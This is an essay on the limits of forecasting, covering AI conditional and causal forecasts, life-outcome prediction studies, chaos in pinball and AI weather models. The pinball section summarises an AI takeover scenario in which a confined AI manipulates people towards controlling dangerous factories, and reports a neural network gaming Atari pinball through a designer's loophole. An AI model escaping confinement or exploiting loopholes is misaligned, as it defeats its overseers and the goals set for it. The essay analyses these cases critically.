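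Schwarz hasn't worked out where his reasoning went wrong, and says he may just have been unlucky. One of his interviewers, Nathan Labenz, described a more expensive failure. Labenz had worked at a firm that modelled risk for the American mortgage company Fannie Mae, using spreadsheets full of causal links, and the results were "all totally off". He worried that an assumption such as "housing prices never go down nationwide" could be hidden in a model like FutureSearch's.

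### From conditional to causal forecasts

Someone who wants to act on a forecast usually needs to know what the action would change. A conditional forecast doesn't show this, and FutureSearch gives an example in *Introducing Decision Forecasts*. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI disaster causing more than $1 billion in damage. Its forecast was 62% if the United States passed a law pausing the training of advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't.

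The model gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. Its reasoning was that Congress would act so suddenly only after some great shock, and that the shock, rather than the pause, would make a disaster more likely.

Disasters can be more common with a safety law than without one, even if the law reduces the risk in every situation. In the following invented example, 100 of 1,000 possible futures contain a shock.

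| | Disasters when the law passes | Disasters when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Futures with a shock | 30 out of 50 (60%) | 40 out of 50 (80%) |
| Futures without a shock | 1 out of 50 (2%) | 34 out of 850 (4%) |
| All futures | 31 out of 100 (31%) | 74 out of 900 (8%) |

The correct conditional forecasts are 31% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't, even though the law reduces the risk both with and without a shock. The causal forecast has to keep the chance of a shock at 10% in both cases. If the law always passed, the risk would be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2%, or 7.8%. If it never passed, the risk would be 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 4%, or 11.6%. The law therefore lowers the risk by about four percentage points.

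Alexander reports that forecasting researchers have suggested an AI could make forecasts for every combination of many background factors. A person could not realistically do this for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no factors, but for an AI it may simply cost more. At least one company already tries something similar, but he knows of no study of how well it works.

The method has two weaknesses that more computing alone can't fix. It can't adjust for a common cause that nobody thought to include. It also goes wrong if the forecaster holds fixed something that the action would change. For example, a forecast of whether a vaccine saves lives shouldn't hold the number of infections constant, because the vaccine works by preventing infections.

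FutureSearch's own, simpler solution is to tell the forecaster to imagine advising the person who is about to decide, and to predict the outcome under each option. The company recommends this only when a specific person is deciding, has supplied the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grant to a charity usually meets these conditions, while a law passed by Congress doesn't. FutureSearch believes the method works about as well as a very good human adviser, but it bases this on reading the AI's reasoning and gives no accuracy scores.

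AI systems may also be worse at the conditional forecasts that Alexander's approach depends on. He reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what the questions meant. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions. The institute is working on a new test.

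### Replaying a game with one change

Nobody can score a causal forecast of a one-off event in the ordinary way, because we never see what would have happened otherwise. Researchers at the institute therefore used Freeciv, a free strategy game based on *Civilization*, in which computer-controlled nations build cities, develop technology and fight wars. A researcher can save the game, change one thing and play on from the same point.

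Lee, Merrill and Karger published the first results from *ForecastBench-Sim* in June 2026. They gave AI models a written report on a game at turn 60 and asked about later turns. They switched a nation's government to a republic in some copies of the game and added 500 gold to its treasury in others. All nine models forecast the changed games better when they knew about the change.

The benefit was modest, between 0.013 and 0.062, and a check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 when the researchers added a condition that changed nothing. With the real switch to a republic, its score was 0.360, much worse than it would have got by always answering 50%. The model evidently responded to the change and not just to the word "if", but it predicted the consequences badly. The pilot was small and scored each forecast against a single continuation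 of the game, so luck also affected the results.

A larger study with the same main title, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The researchers paused eight games at turn 60 and played each one onward 1,000 times. If a nation captured a city in 300 of the 1,000 continuations, the true probability was about 30%. They could then measure the learning error, which is the squared gap between a forecast and the true probability, without the luck of a single outcome affecting it. The measure also includes some error from missing information, because the models saw a report and not the complete state of the game.

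For the conditional questions in this study, each of 24 models forecast an event, was given one true fact about what happened after turn 60 of the unaltered game, and forecast the event again. When the fact should have changed the probability by more than five percentage points, the models changed their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they changed them by the wrong amount, and on average the forecasts did not improve.

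| Forecast, after the fact is revealed | Average squared gap from the true probability |
|---|---|
| Models' revised forecasts | 0.119 |
| Base rate from other games, ignoring the fact | 0.064 |
| True probability before the fact, ignoring the fact | 0.015 |

A squared gap of 0.119 corresponds to a typical error of about 34 percentage points. The bottom row shows that someone who started with the right probability and ignored the new fact would have had a squared gap of only 0.015. Most of the models' error therefore came from a bad starting forecast. The models also did badly on ordinary questions about the same games, so this experiment doesn't show that conditional questions are especially difficult.

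The comparison with the base rate is somewhat unfair, since the base rate came from other games that the models had not seen. The researchers also used the lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it. More reasoning clearly improved forecasts in Metaculus's tournament, and it might have done so here.

For causal questions, Lee and colleagues used a simulated epidemic instead of Freeciv. They asked how many of 5,000 people would catch a disease after day 20, with or without a vaccination campaign that reached 25%, 50% or 90% of the population. They ran each version 1,000 times. All 23 models beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and the more capable models tended to do best. The models seem to have understood the effect of an action when its mechanism was familiar and the report described it clearly.

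The models could still have been much more accurate if they had reasoned better about the facts in the report. In the case without vaccination, a standard set of epidemic equations beat 17 of the 24 models using only those facts.

It is uncertain how far these results apply outside simulations, where nobody can look up the rules, but at least one weakness carries over. The models tended to underestimate how high quantities could go. The true figure should exceed a forecast's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but in Freeciv it did so 56% of the time in forecasts 150 turns ahead. For historical measles outbreaks in the United States, the true number of cases exceeded that level 82% of the time in forecasts 20 weeks ahead.

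## Life outcomes: thousands of facts about each family and weak predictions

Doctors, banks, landlords and judges routinely predict what will happen to a particular person. Public documents contain few of the facts that matter for such a forecast, so an AI that reads the news has little relevant information. Social scientists have tested how well computers can predict people's lives when researchers have spent years collecting those facts.

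### The Fragile Families Challenge

The best-known test used data from an American study of children born in large cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers interviewed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They also questioned teachers, tested the children and visited their homes.

In 2017 the Fragile Families Challenge turned these records into a competition, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes were the child's school grades and "grit" (perseverance), the household's material hardship, whether the family was evicted, whether the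 child's main carer lost a job, and whether that carer took job training.

The organisers scored the 160 teams by R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everyone)

Teams were scored by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. *The unpredictability of life outcomes* (Salganik and Edin, 2024) reports that the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades, 0.06 for grit and between 0.03 and 0.05 for the three yes-or-no outcomes. Even these scores make the predictions look more accurate than they were, because R² uses squared errors. An R² of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than from predicting the average.

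For a yes-or-no outcome, R² measures how much a forecast improves on the Brier score from always predicting the base rate. About 6% of the families in the training data were evicted, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV)*. Predicting a 6% chance of eviction for every family gives an expected Brier score of 0.056. An R² of 0.05 means a score 5% lower, or about 0.054.

The winners also did only slightly better than a regression with four variables, a simple formula that adds up weighted facts. An expert chose the variables, which were the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and her education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself (or something close to it) at age 9. Many of the 160 teams did worse than the regression.

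The teams used very different methods, yet even the two least similar sets of predictions were closer to each other than the best set was to the truth. All the teams predicted the same families well and the same few badly, usually those far from the average. This suggests that the data held the teams back more than their methods did, though they all learned from the same 2,121 families and could all have missed the same pattern. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton SPIA (2020), the university's school of public affairs, that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables.

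### Trying 484 outcomes

The six outcomes in the Challenge might have happened to be unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, all at age 15 (*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, 2026). These ranged from household income to how often the child ate breakfast on school days.

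The researchers started with more than 15,000 features from birth to age 9. For each outcome they trained up to 15,160 models, which differed in feature selection, model type and settings. They then scored the best-performing approach on families whose data they had not used to choose it.

The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Some outcomes were much easier to predict. The ten most predictable include several versions of height and weight, and removing the repeats leaves six. The last column shows a benchmark that used only the feature most closely related to the outcome.

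| Outcome at age 15 | R² of chosen model | R² with one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Main carer is married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Darkness of skin | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Weight | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |

These are mostly physical traits or circumstances that tend to last. The thousands of models added little to the single best feature. Their median gain over the benchmark was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes.

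A simple model matched the more elaborate chosen model at predicting height, but it needed two features rather than one. The chosen model scored 0.62, far better than a model that used only the child's sex. When the researchers added the child's height percentile at age 9, the simple model also scored 0.62.

Outcomes about parents were easier to predict than outcomes about children, with a median R² of 0.11 compared with 0.02. Measures that combine several answers were also somewhat easier to predict than single answers. For example, the material hardship scale averages answers to 11 questions about hunger, eviction, unpaid bills and similar problems, so chance influences on individual answers partly cancel out.

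The study's numbers are provisional. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used only half of the sample, 2,121 families, and are keeping the other half for a final check after peer review. Their models also selected at most 50 features at a time, which could make them worse at predicting an outcome that depends on hundreds of small influences. However, for the five outcomes that appear in both studies, the models scored close to the Challenge winners, who could use any number of features.

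### Why similar families end up differently

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the models had missed. They deliberately included many children whose grades the winning model had predicted badly. Each family's main interviewer knew neither the prediction nor the child's grades, which reduced the temptation to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

The researchers traced the irreducible error, which remains even with the best possible use of the recorded facts, to three sources. One is events that happen after the last measurement. A girl they call Bella had a happy childhood and parents with steady jobs, and the model predicted a grade average of 3.06 on a scale from 1 to 4. The survey ended when she was 9, and her father died unexpectedly some time later. Her mother became depressed, Bella began to struggle at school, and her average at 15 was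 1.50.

A trivial event can also make a prediction wrong. Charles went to an online school and normally worked upstairs, where his parents could see him. In the term the survey asked about, he worked in the basement and often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15, and it recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs. A forecast of his average over several years might have been about right.

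A second source of error is facts that researchers could have recorded but didn't. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities when Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. Her grandparents provided health insurance and an address that got her into a better school. The model didn't have this information and predicted a grade average of 3.04. Her actual average was 3.75.

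The third source is facts recorded too coarsely. At age 9, Hennessey described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest of four answers. In the interview she described physical fights and said her mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. The model's data on this point did not distinguish her from any other child who had picked that answer. The model predicted 2.71, but her average was 1.25.

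These stories are plausible, but people told them after the fact. Some children lose a parent and keep their grades up, and 40 interviews can't show how much a father's death usually matters. Lundberg and colleagues also did not find a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better, because the decisive fact was different in each family.

### Too few people, or too few facts about each?

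"More data" can mean more people to learn from or more facts about each person. Either could have been the main shortage in the Challenge. If each of the 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. A model with one term for each of 1,000 features and one for each pair of them has 500,500 numbers to estimate, from about 2,000 families. The data may contain patterns that no method could find with so few families. More families would help with that, but they would not add facts missing from the data, such as that Lola had a helpful neighbour.

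Some European countries keep registers of the income, education, work and family of everyone who lives there, so studies that use them are hardly limited by the number of people. According to *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026), a model called life2vec was trained on the records of six million Danes. It treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. Its developers showed that these sequences help predict deaths and other outcomes.

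A Dutch competition is a better test of which shortage matters more, because teams predicted the same outcome from a large register and from a small survey with richer questions. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to use data from 2020 or earlier to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. The register provided training data on about four million people. The survey covered only 987, but it also asked about their health, values, relationships and whether they intended to have children.

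The organisers scored the predictions by F1, which combines two shares. P is the share of predicted births that happened, and R is the share of actual births that the model predicted:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The best register model scored 0.59 and the best survey model 0.76. The table turns the reported percentages into approximate numbers for 1,000 people.

| Per 1,000 people | Register model | Survey model |
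|---|---|---|
| Had a child | 150 | 220 |
| Predicted to have a child | 175 | 160 |
| Correctly predicted to have a child | 96 | 145 |

The survey model led partly because more people in the survey had children, which makes a high F1 easier to get. Correcting for this lowered its score to 0.63, much closer to the other model's. When both models predicted the same people, the survey model still had the smaller squared error, even though it had learned from about one four-thousandth as many people.

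Sivak and colleagues also varied the number of people. With a sample as small as the survey, the register model scored 0.50. It improved until it had about 100,000 people, and the millions after that added almost nothing. So a shortage of people does limit predictions from a typical survey, but predictions remain mediocre even with a national register, which has more than enough people.

Facts about each person made a larger difference. A simple model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have a child scored 0.64 on the survey, and 62% of the submitted models failed to beat it. Two of the best models scored substantially lower when the researchers removed the answers about intentions and left only the other survey answers. Adding the register model's predictions to the survey model raised its score from 0.63 to 0.68 for people with both kinds of data.

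The shortage of facts was therefore the tighter limit for births, but this may be less true for the American families. Most people have some say in whether they have a child, so asking them about it is unusually informative. No question to a nine-year-old is nearly as informative about an eviction six years later. The American models also learned from only about 2,000 families, and at that sample size the Dutch register model was still improving as it got more data.

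### Have newer AI methods helped?

Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning and did not try language models or TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many other tables of data. They call TabPFN's performance on their data an open question. Both kinds of model could in principle make up for having too few people in the dataset, because they have already been trained on other data. For example, a language model can learn that an apprenticeship often leads to a vocational certificate without being trained on thousands of German biographies.

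LifeSentence was an attempt to use this advantage. Liu, Xi and their co-authors took an existing language model and trained it further on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. They cut off each history at a random point and had the model predict the next event.

| Method | Right event | Right event and right age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Best older method | 58.2% | 15.0% |

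Most of the gain was in timing. Some of these events also follow almost automatically from the previous one, as the end of military service follows its start. This makes the test easier than predicting a teenager's grades six years ahead.

The model also produced long forecast chains, covering 23 years of a person's life on average. Of the kinds of event that occurred in either the predicted life or the real one, about 63% occurred in both. Some of that overlap requires no insight into the individual, since most people finish school, work and retire. Asked when a particular event would happen, the model was off by 4.2 years on average. Such forecasts could be useful for studying typical careers, but they are far from a detailed prediction of one person's future.

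In the Dutch competition, newer methods gave no advantage. One team adapted life2vec and another trained a language model on life histories written out as text. Both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner's 0.59, which came from a well-established method that combines many decision trees. The competition took place in 2024 and each team could submit only one register model, so current language models might do better. But very different methods reached nearly the same score, and combining them didn't help. The five best models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. A stronger model would have to find something in the registers that all of these methods missed.

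### Can anyone say where the ceiling is?

Sivak and colleagues tried to calculate how accurate a forecast of births could ever be. They simulated a population in which only age, having a partner and wanting a child affected who tried to conceive. Everyone acted on their intentions, which never changed. Chance then determined in which month a couple conceived, whether the pregnancy led to a birth and whose contraception failed. The researchers gave a model all three facts about each simulated person, so that chance was the only remaining source of error.

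This model reached an F1 between 0.86 and 0.94 for a population like the survey's, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. The best real model scored 0.76. Biological chance therefore seems to explain part of the shortfall from a perfect score, with the rest due to missing facts, imperfect methods or other kinds of chance.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The simulation left out couples separating, losing jobs and changing their minds, which makes its ceiling too high. It also treated differences in fertility between people of the same age as luck, which makes the ceiling too low because medical tests might detect some of those differences. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that much of the chance is irreducible in practice because nobody is likely to collect data on individual cells and monthly cycles.

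Yan and Rahal object to declaring any limit of this kind, because nobody knows what researchers will be able to measure later. For example, biologists could not measure epigenetic data (chemical marks that affect how genes work) on a large scale until recently. Yan and Rahal also worry that calling lives unpredictable will discourage governments from using better forecasts to prevent harm.

A more capable AI can add to the data available for prediction by turning ordinary writing into usable facts. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by British people born in 1958, which older statistical methods could not easily analyse. An AI that could interview thousands of families at length might also learn about neighbours like Lola's, if the families were willing to talk.

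Yan and Rahal add that researchers measure outcomes imperfectly too. All six outcomes in the Challenge were self-reported, so a model that predicted a child's true grades perfectly would still be marked wrong whenever the child misremembered them. Predictability also depends on how the question is worded, since it is easier to predict whether someone will ever have a child than when.

Their argument is convincing against anyone who treats an R² of 0.03 as a fact about human life in general, but it is a much weaker reason to expect accurate predictions, because the possibility of collecting new data doesn't show that the data would help. Better measurement could also reduce some of the three sources of error more than others. More probing questions at age 9 might have distinguished Hennessey from other children who were "not very close" to their mothers. Whether better data could have helped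 in Bella's case depends on why her father died, which the published account doesn't explain. If he had an illness that was already detectable when she was 9, his medical records could have raised the estimated risk. If he died in an accident years later, a forecaster could have given it only the small probability that applies to any father of his age.

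## Pinball: how small errors grow, and whether control can replace prediction

Forecasters of people's lives lack important facts and don't know exactly how those facts lead to outcomes. In pinball the rules are simple and fully known, yet a tiny error in the ball's starting position soon makes a forecast useless. In an essay for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) used the game to argue that even a superintelligence would face firm limits.

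### Where the factor of five comes from

Heninger analysed a simplified version of pinball that is also the opening example in ChaosBook, a physics textbook on chaos. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat table. A ball moves between them at constant speed, without friction, and bounces off them as light bounces off a mirror. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. The aim is to make the ball bounce as many times as possible before it escapes.

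In a simple case, the real ball and the forecaster's estimate of it move on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart.

1. The balls hit the disk at slightly different points. Because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different direction at each point. For a nearly head-on hit, the two directions differ by an angle of d/R, measured in radians.
2. Turning a mirror by some angle turns the reflected light by twice that angle. The balls therefore leave the disk on paths that spread apart at an angle of 2d/R.
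3. By the time they have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are about L × 2d/R apart.

This gives

new error = (2L/R) × old error = 5 × old error

Glancing hits spread the paths further. A flat wall would not spread them at all, since parallel paths stay parallel after hitting it, so the growth comes from the curve of the disks. It also repeats at every bounce. This is what happens to an error that starts at about the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres:

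| Bounces | Growth of the error | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 3 | 125 | 0.00001 mm |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.002 mm |
| 9 | 2 million | 0.2 mm |
| 12 | 244 million | 24 mm |

After nine bounces, the forecast still looks almost perfect. Three bounces later, the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so the ball may miss a disk that it was forecast to hit in the centre.

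Heninger's figure makes prediction look easier than it is, because the calculation treats the paths as parallel again before each bounce, when they are already spreading apart. Including this spreading raises the growth to nearly sevenfold per bounce for a ball that goes straight back and forth between two disks, and the atom-sized error then reaches 2 cm after ten bounces.

### Why better measurement helps so little

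The same calculation works for any system in which errors grow exponentially at a steady rate:

time until the forecast is useless = ln(tolerable error / initial error) / growth rate

Physicists call the growth rate the Lyapunov exponent, and they call a system chaotic if its errors grow in this way while its motion stays within a limited space and keeps mixing. If we count time in bounces, the growth rate in pinball is ln 5, or about 1.61. If the forecaster starts with an error of one atom's width and can tolerate an error of 2 cm, the forecast lasts ln(200,000,000) / 1.61, or 11.9 bounces.

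Measuring the starting position ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about 1.4 bounces (ln 10 / ln 5). The gain is the same however precise the measurement already was.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 0.000001 mm | 10.4 |
| 0.0000001 mm (an atom) | 11.9 |

On an empty table, by contrast, a small error in the ball's direction grows only in proportion to the distance travelled, so aiming ten times more precisely would make the forecast last ten times as long. When errors grow exponentially instead, much better data can extend a forecast only a little.

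Thinking harder doesn't help either, because a forecaster who knows the rules and calculates perfectly has no learning error left to remove.

Heninger treats the width of an atom as a floor set by quantum mechanics, which seems to be a mistake. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can fix an object's position and momentum together, and it allows much more precision in the position and speed of heavy objects. For a pinball of about 80 grams, it would allow a position error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. This hardly matters to the argument, because ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces under the formula, for a total of 22, and flaws in the ball and the disks would ruin the forecast long before the 22nd bounce.

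### The argument about superintelligence

Heninger accepts that a superintelligence might predict the ball better than people after eight bounces, by designing sharper cameras or more precise machine parts. But it would soon reach the same limit, because chaos "is not a problem that is solvable by applying more cognitive effort".

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) present this as an answer to Laplace. They imagine an intelligence with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics. They argue that even if exact knowledge of the present would give exact knowledge of the future, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system's present doesn't give even approximate knowledge of its distant future. Some tasks therefore have a "low ceiling" that no amount of intelligence can raise.

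AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies this to a kind of story people tell about advanced AI. A confined AI says something that slightly changes a listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a long series of events that ends with the AI controlling dangerous factories. The plan requires every prediction in the chain to be right, and at some point the chain would probably run into something chaotic.

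This part of the argument is convincing. In the three-disk game, a ball that stays in play can go to either of the other two disks after each bounce, so it has more than a million possible routes over 20 bounces. Even a perfect reasoner could not predict the ball's route from any measurement that people could realistically make.

Heninger also claims, more boldly, that someone who can't predict what will happen can't plan a strategy that works consistently. If so, chaos would limit what an AI can achieve as well as what it can foresee.

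### Predicting the odds

Forecasters can often predict averages when they can't predict paths. ChaosBook explains that physicists who study chaotic systems give up on individual paths and calculate the range of possible outcomes instead. In pinball, they can calculate how quickly balls escape. If one ball in four survives each bounce, about one in 1,000 will still be in play after five bounces, though nobody can tell in advance which ones.

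A casino or an insurer may need only these odds, but they are much less useful to someone who has to know where a particular ball will go.

The odds themselves can also be unpredictable. Heninger and Johnson point out that some chaotic systems have several patterns of behaviour and may settle into any of them, depending on small differences at the start. In others, the averages drift chaotically. They think a superintelligence might find regularities that people have missed, but it could not recover the detail that chaos has made unpredictable.

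### Steering the ball

Some people are far better at pinball than others, so it is not a game of pure chance. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores many points and returns it to the flippers. They keep the ball out of the chaotic part of the table as much as possible.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this undermines Heninger's conclusion. The calculation describes a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't show how well a player can do. Gwern says experts can keep a ball in play for days and stop mainly because they are tired. They would play no differently if the calculation had given 120 bounces instead of 12.

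Gwern argues more generally that control can make up for poor prediction. Suppose a machine tracks the ball and can push it back to within 0.001 mm of its planned path after every bounce. The error grows to 0.005 mm by the next disk, and the machine corrects it again. The ball can follow the plan for thousands of bounces, even though the machine never forecasts more than one bounce ahead. A slower machine that could act only after every sixth bounce would face errors of about 16 mm and would have to move the ball some 3,000 times as far. Quick reactions, good forecasts and strong pushes can therefore partly replace one another. Gwern gives the example of fusion reactors, where fairly simple but very fast controllers keep a chaotic plasma in place.

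AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) explains that to control a chaotic system, the controller has to act on the same kind of disturbance that the chaos amplifies, before the error has grown too large. If the controller loses contact, the errors start growing again. In Heninger's version of the game, the player can't touch the ball after launching it, so the limit on prediction also limits the score. Gwern's answer depends on having more ways to act than those rules allow, as people usually do in the real world.

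A neural network playing Atari's pinball video game found an extreme version of this strategy. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined which parts of the screen influenced the network's moves and found that it ignored the flippers. It nudged the table to guide the ball to a high-scoring switch, then kept nudging so that the ball rolled back and forth over the switch indefinitely. A real machine would probably have registered a "tilt" and stopped the player. The network did well by making the ball's path easy to predict, but this worked only because the game's designers had left a loophole.

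Gwern also says that neural networks are good at predicting chaotic systems. This may be true over short horizons, but Stochastic Lifestyle's *How chaotic is chaos?* warns that some AI papers overstate their accuracy on them. Even if a network learns a system's rules from data, the formula for how long a forecast stays accurate still applies.

AI Impacts concedes that an AI could beat people at pinball by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table. Heninger has shown that there is a limit on predicting the path of an undisturbed ball. Gwern has shown that this doesn't imply a low limit on how well pinball can be played, but not that an AI could control whatever it can't predict.

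### Adapting without control

Short forecasts can replace long ones even for someone who has no influence over events. The economists Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, modelled a decision-maker who has to keep adapting to a changing world, such as a firm that sets its output while prices move. In each period the firm chooses a level X, and afterwards it learns which level, θ, would have been best. Its cost is

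½(X − θ)² + ½α(X − previous X)²

The first term is the cost of having chosen the wrong level. The second is the cost of changing the level, scaled by α. Because the change is squared, moving ten units at once costs ten times as much as moving one unit in each of ten periods. The firm therefore has a reason to want early warnings, which let it adjust gradually.

The firm receives new forecasts of every future period as time passes. To see which horizons matter most, the economists gave the firm a fixed amount of forecast precision and calculated how it should divide this between short and long forecasts. In a draft of the paper, Millner and Heyen (2018) reported that most of the precision should go to forecasts one to four periods ahead, and very little to those more than ten periods ahead, even when change is very expensive.

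This is because a bad long-range forecast can do only limited damage if a better one arrives before the event. When the economists ignored this and valued each forecast separately, long-range forecasts often looked more valuable than short-range ones.

The result doesn't apply to decisions people can make only once. The American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021) gives the example of farmers, who can't switch crops if the weather turns bad two months after planting. The model also treats errors in either direction as equally bad and leaves out irreversible mistakes. A city can raise a sea wall in stages as forecasts improve, but it can't undo the damage from flooding a valley for a dam in the wrong place.

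Millner and Heyen assume that the decision-maker doesn't affect the world, so their model supports adapting to events but doesn't show that an AI could steer them. But an AI that can easily revise its plans may benefit more from many accurate short forecasts than from one long, detailed chain.

### How much are human affairs like pinball?

Chaos matters to a forecast only if errors grow quickly relative to its horizon. ChaosBook notes that the solar system is chaotic, yet astronomers have no trouble predicting where the planets will be next year. In weather, errors grow fast enough to limit detailed forecasts to about two weeks.

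Nobody has a comparable rate of error growth for politics or for a person's life. AI Impacts found evidence of both chaotic and orderly behaviour at every scale it examined, from single nerve cells to traffic. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary recordings of whole-brain activity show chaos or just noise. ChaosBook says chaos theory has had little practical success in economics and the life sciences because the data are so noisy.

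AI Impacts argues that even the best possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original's activity within about a second. If so, an AI could not predict a person's every thought by simulating their brain. But it could still predict that someone with a steady job will probably go to work tomorrow, because this doesn't depend on when each nerve cell fires.

People and institutions, unlike pinball disks, also correct many small disturbances. A commuter who misses one train takes the next and has much the same day. A central bank raises interest rates when inflation goes above its target, which makes inflation easier to predict than if nobody responded. Other disturbances grow. A few hundred votes can decide a close election and change a country's policies for years.

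Human affairs are therefore probably a mixture of stable periods and moments when small differences matter a great deal. An able forecaster might learn to recognise these moments and say that the outcome is highly uncertain. It could also plan around them, as professional pinball players do. But steering people is harder than steering a ball, because rivals can notice the attempt and resist it.

The pinball calculation can't show how many political or personal events are impossible for any forecaster to predict, because the number 12 depends on the size and spacing of three disks.

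### Forecasts that change the outcome

Unlike pinballs, people respond to forecasts about themselves. AI Impacts describes financial markets as "anti-inductive". If someone finds a profitable pattern in prices, traders will exploit it until it disappears, so a successful forecasting method can destroy the pattern it relies on.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if its customers trust it and a 90% chance if they expect it to fail and withdraw their money. If everyone believes the forecaster, a published forecast of either 10% or 90% will be correct. Both have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so a forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the 10% forecast, which makes the bank safer.

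## The weather: better models, imperfect measurements and a disputed limit

Weather is chaotic, but forecasters measure it far more thoroughly than anyone measures politics or people's lives. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) receives about 800 million observations a day and prepares about 60 million for use in its forecasts (Modigliani, Sandu and colleagues, 2026, *From space to forecast*). Most come from about 90 satellite instruments, and the rest from weather stations, balloons, aircraft, ships and buoys.

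These observations still don't give the temperature and wind everywhere. Satellites detect radiation, from which scientists have to infer temperature and humidity. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) explains that the centre combines the observations with a recent short-range forecast to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere. The next forecast starts from this estimate, called an analysis. ECMWF has reconstructed the weather of past decades in a similar way, and most AI weather models learn from this record, called ERA5.

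### A forecast chain with 60 steps

*WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the leading AI weather models, built by Google. The model uses the weather of the last two six-hour periods to predict the next six hours. It then uses its own prediction as the latest weather to predict the six hours after that, and continues until it has a 15-day forecast after 60 steps.

This is a forecast chain, and the chain rule applies to it. Write W₁ for the weather in the first six-hour period of the forecast, W₂ for the second and so on, with W₀ and W₋₁ for the two periods before the forecast starts. Then

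P(all 60 periods) = P(W₁ given W₀ and W₋₁) × P(W₂ given W₁ and W₀) × P(W₃ given W₂ and W₁) × …

There are too many possible paths to list, so the model produces 64 of them by adding different random noise to each run. If 16 of the 64 runs have rain in Paris on the eighth day, the forecast chance of rain is 25%.

Weather forecasters can make such a long chain work because every step is the same kind of problem. The laws of physics don't change from one step to the next, and the weather doesn't react to forecasts. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, an influential earlier model, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015, which contain about 54,000 six-hour steps. Many steps in a chain of political events, by contrast, have no close precedent. Weather forecasters also learn quickly how well they did. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, a public leaderboard, scores AI and physics-based forecasts every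 day.

### How good the AI models are

Physics-based models calculate the weather from equations for the motion of air, while AI models learn from past weather how one state leads to the next. Researchers compare them using the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better. The CRPS extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature.

Rasp and colleagues tested WeatherNext 3 at weather stations that they had left out of its training. For short-range temperature forecasts, its CRPS was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts with slightly different initial conditions. Some of this gain comes from adjusting to local features such as a station's height. Rasp and colleagues also compared WeatherNext 3 with ECMWF's own AI ensemble over six weeks in summer 2026, and found it about 10% better at forecasting conditions higher in the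 atmosphere up to a week ahead.

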